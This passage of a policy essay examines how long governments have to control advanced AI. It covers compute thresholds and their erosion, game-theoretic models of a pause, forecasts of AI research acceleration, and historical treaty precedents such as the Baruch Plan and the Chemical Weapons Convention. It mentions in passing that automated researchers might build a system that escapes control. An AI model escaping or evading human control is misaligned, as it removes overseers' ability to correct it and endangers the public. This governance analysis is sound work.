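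Another threshold comes when AI research no longer needs people. Controls that work through scientists, such as interviews, publishing bans and protection for whistleblowers, then lose most of their force. Limits on chips could still work, because automated researchers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. Those limits would fail if the automated research could keep speeding up on the chips it already had. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines such a self-sustaining loop as one in which AI progress accelerates with no growth in computing or in the number of human researchers.

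The same paper distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can perform from the amount of research it produces per unit of computing. Improving only the second eventually hits a bottleneck, because people must still do the remaining tasks. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the other 10 percent at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Rules that bind those people would therefore matter until the human share was close to zero. There is no agreed measure of how automated AI research has become, so it could reach this point without governments knowing.

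It also becomes too late for limits on computing once someone can train a dangerous model on hardware too small or scattered to monitor. Governments could then no longer find a careless developer, even if careful developers still had their AI under control.

Finally, one state or company might gain a decisive advantage, a lead in capability large enough to disarm or dominate all rivals. It would then be too late for a treaty between equals, because the leader would not need to bargain and nobody could make it keep its promises. The leader could still restrain AI by itself if it controlled its own systems.

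These points can fall years apart. AI research might be fully automated in 2028 inside a few very large data centres, which inspectors could still find and switch off. Training on hidden hardware might stay impractical until 2032. One company might gain a decisive advantage in between, or no company ever might. So a forecast that AI will automate research by 2028 does not mean that chip controls will be useless by then. It is still a reason to hurry, because automated researchers would probably find ways to train models with less computing, and they might build a system that escapes.

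### How a limit on computing wears away

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of $r$ each year. After $t$ years, a model that once took $C_0$ operations to train takes $C_0 / r^t$. For a model at the draft agreement's ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP, three years at a threefold annual fall give

$$\frac{10^{24}}{3^3} \approx 3.7 \times 10^{22} \text{ FLOP},$$

and three years at a sixfold fall give

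$$\frac{10^{24}}{6^3} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The draft lets anyone own 16 H100 chips without declaring them. On those chips, the first run would take about 27 days and the second a little over three days. The second run is also below the level at which a developer has to ask permission.

Scher and colleagues cite the threefold rate as an estimate. The sixfold rate is only an illustration of faster progress, but it is not extreme, since efficiency research would have to go only about 1.6 times as fast to produce it ($3^{1.63} \approx 6$).

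How long the largest training runs remain visible matters more. GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips, and intelligence services might miss a site with 1,000. A project that small could repeat the run in the same time on the same type of chip only if the computing needed fell a hundredfold. That would take 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. If a truly dangerous model would need ten times as much computing as Astra, it would take 6.3 or 3.9 years. Faster chips would shorten all these times.

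Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, but they would then be regulating smaller and smaller computers and increasingly harmless work. The draft's limits on research would slow the erosion, and if they cut the rate to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years. Starting early would also help, because Scher and colleagues expect a longer delay to make it more likely that hardware will spread and that today's bottlenecks in the chip supply will loosen.

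### Why a pause that everyone keeps gets harder to keep

A pause could also run out after governments had agreed to it in good time. Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly by its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already discovered. If $G$ is the gap between them, $a$ the follower's own monthly progress and $\delta$ the share of the gap that borrowed knowledge closes each month, then a follower facing a halted leader catches up after

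$$T = \frac{1}{\delta} \ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right) \text{ months}.$$

This simple version holds $a$ constant. Borrowing slows as less is left to borrow, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In Gan's main example it takes 12 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

Now suppose that both countries stop training more capable models but keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing doubles every six months and that four times the computing doubles the speed of research. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that cheated on the first day. It would catch the still-paused leader in 8.6 months instead of 12, or in 5.7 months if it waited two years before cheating. The longer the pause lasted, the less time the leader would have to discover the cheating and restart its own programme, even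 though its visible lead had not changed.

Inspections have to make cheating a bad bet within that time. In Gan's example, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 units to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating without an answer from the other side is worth 3.2. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, cheating stops paying when

$$1 \times p + 3.2 \times (1 - p) = 2.5,$$

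or $p \approx 0.32$. Inspectors who have half as long must look about twice as hard to have the same chance of catching the cheat. But neither country will spend more on inspections than it gains by avoiding the race, which is 1.5 units. With the costs Gan chose, the necessary spending passes that limit after 18.9 months, and voluntary cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

How long a pause could last also depends heavily on other conditions. If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, the pause would be worth more to them and could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch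 up in 4.4 months, and at the original monitoring cost the two countries could not begin a pause.

Gan does not present these dates as estimates of how long a real treaty would last, and there is no evidence for the values he assigns to survival and control. The mechanism is more believable than the dates. It depends on the continued growth of computing, so an agreement that froze the stock of chips able to train models would stop it. Replacing those chips, as the plan of October 2026 proposes, would go further than freezing the stock. Anyone who wants a pause of several years, such as the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, has a strong reason to include such a measure.

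A 32 percent chance is also a low standard. It is enough to deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Governments that feared extinction would want much better odds.

Their fear would also make cheating harder to deter, because the deterrent in the model is the threat to resume racing. When Gan uses the scenario's risk, an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather stay paused than respond to cheating by racing. The threat is then empty, and no amount of monitoring helps until about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous. Even then, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. So countries that are terrified of a race have more reason to agree to a pause but are less able to enforce it, unless they can punish cheating by some means other than racing.

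### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from next year to never. Forecasters disagree partly because they have different milestones in mind, such as AI that writes software by itself, AI that does all AI research, or AI that surpasses people at everything.

The strongest recent evidence for the fast view comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of test results. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure uncertain.

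AI is still some way from doing research without people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. Anthropic's researchers still use it mainly as an assistant. Those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because helping individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that an eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the true gain.

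Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help other developers. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It estimated more broadly that capabilities are advancing 1.3 to 3 times as fast as before. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months but said it was not confident of this.

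In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes the findings to mean that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. He also notes that informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. OpenAI has a slightly later target of March 2028 for an AI researcher that can advance the field, but this is a company goal and not an independent forecast. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so the worry is no longer confined to the companies' critics.

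The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. In 2025 its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI learns to program with full autonomy in 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. By January 2026 they expected autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*. Their more recent updates again point to an early date. They are also unsure how long it would take to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan reports that their median forecasts for this step range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it takes even longer.

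In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. METR was also more cautious in an earlier study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, where it judged that AI might match human researchers on difficult projects lasting months "in under a decade" if trends held.

Ramez Naam makes the best current case for the slow view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Forecasters often extrapolate from the length of the test tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. Naam compares these curves with data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a test with a right answer. At OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than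 the forecasts implied. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published any of similar quality, so his findings and METR's could both be true. AI might be improving faster on tasks that are easy to check than on real research. In that case, the second point of no return is further off than the test results suggest.

Some people expect no such milestone. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees "no risk superintelligence is coming" and worries instead about the people who control AI.

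In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that underlies modern AI, was asked how long lawmakers had to act. He answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," referring to the time left to set meaningful safeguards. He also said that many researchers now expect superintelligence in "only a few years". The two timelines are consistent if safeguards take a couple of years to have any effect. NDTV Profit places his answer in a closed briefing at the Capitol, whereas Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, reports that he gave it as he left the meeting on 16 September.

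### A time budget

Suppose, purely for illustration, that governments need 6 months to recognise the danger, 6 to decide what to do, 18 to negotiate an agreement and 12 to build the means of verifying it. These stages take 42 months if they happen one after another, but 30 if engineers build the verification system while diplomats negotiate.

| Schedule, starting in December 2026 | Months | Controls in force |
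|---|---|---|
| Every stage in sequence | 42 | June 2030 |
| Building alongside negotiation | 30 | June 2029 |
| The same, with negotiation cut to 9 months | 24 | December 2028 |
| Building alongside negotiation, but recognition takes two years | 48 | December 2030 |

All four schedules are too slow if Mowshowitz's extrapolation is right, and they also miss OpenAI's target of March 2028. They are all comfortably in time if superintelligence arrives in 2034. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on the schedule and on how fast computing needs fall. If they fall sixfold a year, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could repeat the Astra run from about mid-2029. The 30-month schedule would just beat that date, and the 42-month schedule would miss it by almost a year. If they fall threefold a year, the date moves to early 2031 and both schedules are in time.

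Negotiation is the longest stage, but cutting it from 18 months to 9 saves only 6 months if the inspectors' equipment is built at the same time, because the equipment still takes a year. Recognition matters most, because every month it takes delays the whole schedule by a month. It is also the hardest stage to predict, since officials cannot plan when they will become alarmed. A government that needs two years to recognise the danger loses more time than it could save by halving the negotiations.

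Some of the work can start before there is alarm. If engineers built the verification tools now and diplomats had a draft they could agree on in six months, the total would fall to 18 months, ending in June 2028. Scher and colleagues published their draft partly for this purpose. Companies can also gain time by slowing down, though they have gained little so far. Business Standard reports that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is a quarter of the time the budget allows for recognition, and the delay applies to only one company.

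### Institutions at their usual speed

The budget assumes that technology keeps advancing at its current rate during negotiations. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a century of progress compressed into a decade while human institutions keep their usual speed. At ten times the current rate, the 42 months in the budget would contain 35 years of progress, and even the 30-month schedule would contain 25. By the time governments signed an agreement, the machines it was written for would have become obsolete several times over.

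Nothing measured so far is close to this. At the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic, 42 months would bring seven years' worth of progress, and only in AI. But METR's earlier study mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of AI progress into months. If those models are right, a schedule that looks adequate when negotiations begin could turn out to be far too slow by the time they are half finished.

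One reply is that AI would speed up governments too. It could help inspectors search satellite images, purchase records and data centre logs, and help diplomats draft clauses and look for loopholes. In Gan's model, halving the cost of monitoring adds about 13 months to the pause. If AI also halved the time needed for negotiation and construction, the 30-month schedule would shrink to 21 months.

AI helps least with the steps most likely to use up the time left. If states negotiate while verification systems are being built, and the negotiation takes longer, halving only the building time saves nothing. AI can collect evidence of danger, but politicians still have to believe it, and legislatures still have to vote. A state would also hesitate to rely on inspection software that its rival might have built or tampered with, and the rival could use AI to hide a secret project. If recognizing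 the danger and deciding how to respond still took a year in total, a tenfold acceleration of progress would fit a decade's worth into that year.

Governments could go faster by letting AI make the decisions as well. Amodei opposes handing government to AI, though he accepts more autonomy for specific tasks such as developing drugs. A government that left its AI policy to a system far more capable than its own officials would save time but lose the control it was trying to keep.

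## How quickly governments have acted on other dangers

The time budget allowed 18 months to negotiate an agreement on AI and 12 months to build the means to verify it. Past agreements test both those guesses and premise 2, which is that states accept intrusive controls only when badly frightened.

The table gives dates for nine cases. Deciding which events count as the first warning and the trigger takes some judgement, because diplomats had often been talking for years before the event that people remember.

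| Case | First warning | Triggering event | Agreement | In force | How intrusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | July 1944, Niels Bohr's memorandum | August 1945, Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None; talks failed in December 1946 | Never | Extreme: a world authority would have run all dangerous nuclear plants |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific | October 1962, Cuban missile crisis | August 1963 | October 1963 | None: states watch each other from outside |
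| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1958, Irish proposal at the UN | October 1964, China's first test | July 1968 | March 1970 | Moderate: inspectors check declared material in states without the bomb |
| Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections | 1981, a former inspector's testimony to the US Senate | 1991, discoveries in Iraq | May 1997 | Country by country | High: inspectors also look for undeclared work |
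| Montreal Protocol | 1974, research on chlorofluorocarbons | May 1985, report of the Antarctic ozone hole | September 1987 | January 1989 | Low: governments report their own figures |
| Convention on early notification | March 1979, Three Mile Island accident | April 1986, Chernobyl | September 1986 | October 1986 | Low: a duty to report accidents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1915, first large gas attack | March 1988, gassing of Halabja | January 1993 | April 1997 | High: routine and short-notice inspections |
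| Basel III banking rules | 2005, paper by the economist Raghuram Rajan | September 2008, collapse of Lehman Brothers | December 2010 | In stages from 2013 | Low: each country supervises its own banks |
| Pandemic Agreement | 2003, SARS | January 2020, COVID-19 | May 2025 | Needs 60 ratifications | Low: no inspections |

### The Baruch Plan

The nearest precedent for worldwide control of AI is a failed 1946 offer by the United States to put atomic technology under an international body. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and scientists were still developing the technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a rare moment when influential people inside a state with a monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

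Warnings about a nuclear arms race began before the atomic bomb existed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wrote to President Roosevelt in July 1944 that only international control could prevent an arms race after the war. He wanted Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks. Bohr thought he had made an impression when they met in August, but Roosevelt mainly came away believing that Bohr might be a security risk. In September two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested international inspections.

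After Hiroshima these ideas became official policy within months. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The following March a State Department committee, relying on experts led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report concluded that inspections alone would not work, because a state that lawfully ran its own uranium plants could secretly divert material, and inspectors would have to catch it in the act. It therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any national plant of that kind would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state would get all of them if the system collapsed.

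States could still run power stations, using "denatured" fuel from the Authority. This was uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that was supposed to make it useless in a bomb. The report acknowledged that a country with enough skill could remove the additive, and other scientists soon criticized the idea, correctly, as impractical. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous and productive uses can be cleanly separated. The inference-only chips in the October 2026 plan are meant to separate uses in this way, so that plan depends just as heavily on whether engineers can keep the restriction from being bypassed.

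The American representative on the commission was Bernard Baruch, a financier who refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report. He presented his own version on 14 June 1946, telling the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, but Baruch's changes made it harder for Moscow to accept. He wanted swift punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, with no Security Council veto over it. He also left mining and refining to private companies. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States kept its bombs and gave up little until later, so Washington could get the information it wanted and then withdraw.

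Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, saw the problem at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Under the plan, it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to continue. Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, since a country that broke the treaty would face the threat of war whatever the voting rules.

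Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violations under its own laws. Either plan would have left one side exposed while it waited for the other to keep its word. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts that the commission dissolved in 1952 and that the IAEA, which followed in 1957, was much weaker. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

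Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of the Baruch Plan "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to getting his own bomb, and he would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that makes a similar judgement, that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. By the middle of 1946 Washington had lost hope too, and both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the two powers, or leaders who looked much further ahead.

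Whether this supports premise 2 depends on whether one counts the fear of the public or that of officials. Many members of the public feared that atomic weapons would destroy cities in the next major war. American officials were much calmer. Most looked no more than a decade ahead and expected the United States to keep its lead for that long. Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and later compared its industry with America's as "oxcart-versus-automobile". Groves controlled the secret information, so few people could contradict him. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, much as Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted.

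So, as we would expect from premise 2, the people who had to give something up were not badly frightened of an arms race. They were afraid of the Soviet Union, though, and that fear worked against international control. When news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946, support for international control fell sharply among the public and officials. The Soviet test of 1949 frightened the US government into building the hydrogen bomb. In terms of the earlier calculation, a higher chance of fear ($f$) would have helped little while the chance that fear leads to restraint ($r$) stayed so low.

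The failure of the Baruch Plan cannot establish that worldwide control is impossible, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing that conclusion from a single episode. The plan also shows how quickly a government can adopt a radical idea. In the summer of 1944, no government supported a world authority with rights over every country's uranium. Two years later, ten months after Hiroshima, it was the declared policy of the United States, the most powerful country in the world. The lack of government support for similar AI proposals today is therefore not a good reason to dismiss them.

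### Quick agreements that kept inspectors out

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good example of fear leading rivals to restrain themselves. American, British and Soviet diplomats had discussed a ban on nuclear tests since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but underground tests were easy to confuse with earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, just under ten months after the crisis began.

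The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by leaving out underground tests, because banning those would have required inspectors. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere. It did not end the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. A treaty banning all tests, with inspections, was not adopted until 1996 and has still not entered into force.

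A similar AI agreement would cover only what rivals can observe from outside, such as the largest data centres. States could conclude it quickly, but they would have a strong incentive to shift their efforts to whatever it left out, as they did when they moved nuclear tests underground. For AI, that could mean small hidden sites or research into more efficient training.

Governments reached an agreement even faster after Chernobyl, but it required even less of them. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government kept quiet until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, states adopted a convention obliging governments to notify others of any accident whose radiation might cross a border. It entered into force a month later. Reporting such an accident embarrasses a government but does not reveal its secrets, and reporting accidents at weapons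 sites remained voluntary. States did not adopt rules on reactor safety until 1994, and even those rely on governments reviewing each other's reports.

The Montreal Protocol took longer but achieved more. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Twenty-eight months later, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely. Each government reports its own production and trade, and members restrict trade with countries outside the treaty. The treaty has no factory inspections, but there are few producers, and scientists can measure the gases in the atmosphere.

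### How states came to accept inspectors

Governments have usually taken much longer to agree on inspections inside a country. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a response to the spread of civil reactors as well as bombs. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) traces that spread to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" policy of 1953, which offered the bargain on which the IAEA is based. China's first nuclear test in 1964 made the negotiations more urgent, but they still took almost four more years. Negotiators did not settle the detailed inspection rules until 1971.

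The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections in every member state except the five that already had the bomb. This makes it a poor model for AI, where the two leading countries most need inspection. Inspections also covered only the nuclear material that states declared, and Iraq exploited this gap. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting for years.

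The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme led the Security Council to impose inspections anywhere in the country within weeks of the ceasefire, but governments took until 1997 to agree on the Additional Protocol for other countries. The protocol, which states can choose whether to adopt, gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places a government has not declared as nuclear sites, sometimes at a few hours' notice. Iraq's programme alarmed governments less than Hiroshima had, and most states that adopted the protocol did so calmly, as part of ordinary diplomacy.

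Chemical weapons are a stronger counterexample to premise 2. A 1925 protocol banned their use in war but not their manufacture, and talks on a complete ban began in Geneva in the late 1960s. In March 1988 Iraq gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing thousands. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature almost five years later and entered into force in April 1997. It requires states to declare and destroy their stocks, and it opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site, and only a three-quarters vote of the governing council can stop it. The draft AI agreement, by contrast, would let either the United States or China block an inspection alone.

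No major power thought its survival depended on a chemical weapons treaty, though the gas attack on Halabja had shocked people and soldiers in the Gulf War had feared gas. Governments could accept the 1993 convention because the Cold War was over and because gas is not much use against well-equipped troops, so armies gave up little. The American chemical industry also supported the convention, partly because countries outside it would face limits on trade. Even so, the convention's inspections are less intrusive in practice than on paper. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, and a 1998 American law lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security.

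The end of the Cold War also helps explain other cases. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which placed inspectors at factory gates, came 33 months after talks resumed, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. In 1962, when both sides were far more afraid, they could not agree on how many inspectors to let in. A state values controls more when it fears a weapon, but inspections are more dangerous for it when it also fears its rival. In the earlier made-up example of a treaty worth 10 units, better relations that made an attack a quarter as likely would cut the expected harm from strict inspection from 20 units to 5. The state would then sign even if it feared the weapon no more than before.

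States have accepted intrusive inspections quickly when a stronger power forced them to. Iraq accepted them in 1991, just after losing a war. In August 2013, Syria's government killed hundreds of people with nerve gas near Damascus, and the United States threatened to bomb it. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within a month, and inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October, about six weeks after the attack. Syria acted because it feared American missiles, not because it feared its own chemical weapons. Nobody is in a position to threaten the United States or China in this way.

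Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. Countries have let inspectors in without being badly frightened when they had little to lose, gained something in return, or had stopped expecting their rivals to attack. A narrower claim still holds: a state does not let hostile rivals inspect a programme it considers vital unless it is badly frightened or forced to. This applies to the United States and China, at least while relations between them remain this poor.

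The dates give the pessimistic view some support. Inspection agreements negotiated in calm periods were slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took 45 months from trigger to agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention 58 months and the Additional Protocol about six years. The 18 months in the time budget would have been enough for the test ban or the Chernobyl convention, but not for these three or the missile treaty. Agreements reached quickly out of fear could have met a short deadline, but they left out inspectors. The full draft agreement of 2025 would not work without inspectors. A limited agreement covering only chip supplies and very large sites would need them less, because states could check much of it from outside.

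However, countries can more easily break a treaty in secret if it has no inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had none, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme into the largest in the world. Germ weapons need only small laboratories, which satellites cannot recognise. Countries could break an AI ban in the same way once dangerous training no longer required large data centres.

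### Emergency action at home

Governments act much faster inside their own borders. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the financial system. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, and share prices crashed. The House passed a revised version on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman's collapse.

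The lockdowns of 2020 took longer to impose but were far more intrusive. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January. Italy locked down the whole country on 9 March, and Britain followed on 23 March, 53 days after the declaration. The police could fine people for leaving home without a good reason. No proposal for controlling AI would interfere as much with ordinary life.

International rules came years after the start of both the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. The Basel III standards, which require banks to hold more capital against losses, came 27 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, and countries phased them in over several years from 2013. World Health Organization (WHO) members adopted the Pandemic Agreement more than five years after the WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency, and many of its provisions are not binding.

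A frightened American government could probably order its companies to stop training frontier models within weeks, because it would not need to negotiate and the companies' largest sites are easy to find. Such an order would gain time if the United States was well ahead, but it would not bind China and might not last. Governments began lifting the lockdowns of 2020 within months, once infections fell and the harm they caused grew. A halt in AI development would be even harder to sustain, because it would have to continue while nothing was visibly going wrong.

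### Why some crises leave lasting rules

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, examines how a crisis might break that deadlock. It compares the financial crisis and the pandemic with WannaCry, a malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017. It finds that crises produce good rules mainly where institutions already exist to write and apply them. Officials can use existing powers quickly in a crisis, but they rarely have time to invent new ones.

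The response to the 2008 financial crisis was arguably a success, though people still dispute how well it worked. Central banks and finance ministries had both the money and the authority to act. Every large economy was suffering at once, and experts broadly agreed on how the panic was spreading. Governments turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system. Poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

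WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded payment to release them. It disrupted more than a third of the trusts that run hospitals and other services in England's National Health Service. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. A lone researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally because no institution was responsible for an international response. Governments had already agreed norms in 2015 on which targets states should leave alone in cyberspace, so the attack could at most have reinforced them, although Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with clarifying them.

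The COVID-19 pandemic is a warning that governments may fail to cooperate even when a danger is urgent and global. It caused more than 7 million recorded deaths, and the true toll is perhaps 19 to 36 million. But governments argued over where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and rich countries competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the pandemic left few or no lasting international arrangements for dealing with similar threats.

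Their explanation is plausible, but three cases cannot establish it. The World Health Organization had existed for more than 70 years when the pandemic began, so having an institution was not enough. They reply that it was weak and could not enforce anything, which is true, but any institution can look weak after it has failed. Their other conditions explain more. Rules were more likely to last when the harm fell on all the major powers alike, its cause was clear, and people trusted the relevant experts.

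Chernobyl fits the finding well, because the IAEA already existed to host the talks and its 1985 voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents gave diplomats a starting point. The test ban also built on years of earlier negotiation. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting AI agreements in advance. They cite the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase down another group of gases. The United States had largely drafted it years earlier. AI has a network of government safety institutes that test models, but no organisation like the IAEA, which by 1986 had inspectors and 29 years of experience. If an emergency came next year, the draft treaty of 2025 would save some time, but governments would still have to create the organisation to run it.

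### How well these cases fit AI

Most of these agreements restrained weapons that already existed. Governments knew what the weapons did and roughly what they would lose by giving them up. AI already has commercial value, but most of the harm people worry about is still only predicted. A recent essay in *Foreign Affairs*, as summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, adds two more differences: nuclear materials are easier to track than the components of AI, and private companies are developing AI faster than states can regulate it.

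Governments came closest to acting on a forecast in the ozone case. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and negotiators signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused it. But CFCs were a small part of the economy, and chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. Superintelligence has no substitute that offers the same profits or military power. Companies could sell more specialised AI instead, which would replace some of the profit but probably wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to dominate its rivals.

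Writing in 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe gave some reasons why AI might be easier to restrain than nuclear weapons were in 1946, and others why it might be harder. They thought that the great powers knew more about each other than those of 1946 and had less directly opposed interests. But a state that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so at some point it can stop building them. They saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. They also expected the accident risks of AI to be harder to manage and to explain to the public.

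In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited defences against ballistic missiles, a technology both were still developing. The treaty is the best evidence against Vinge's claim that competition always wins. Each country feared that a working defence would tempt the other to strike first, and satellites could check the large radars without inspectors on the ground. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. It is only a partial counterexample, because nobody knew whether the defences would work, and both sides continued their research.

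Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, thinks people look too narrowly for precedents. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argues that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons, usually without a treaty. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s until they agreed on guidelines. Her list also includes nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Historians may well undercount such cases, since a technology that nobody builds leaves few records.

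Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. And if superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, its value to them is negative and they have no underlying economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. On this view, governments and companies mainly need to understand the danger accurately, and they don't have to be terrified of it.

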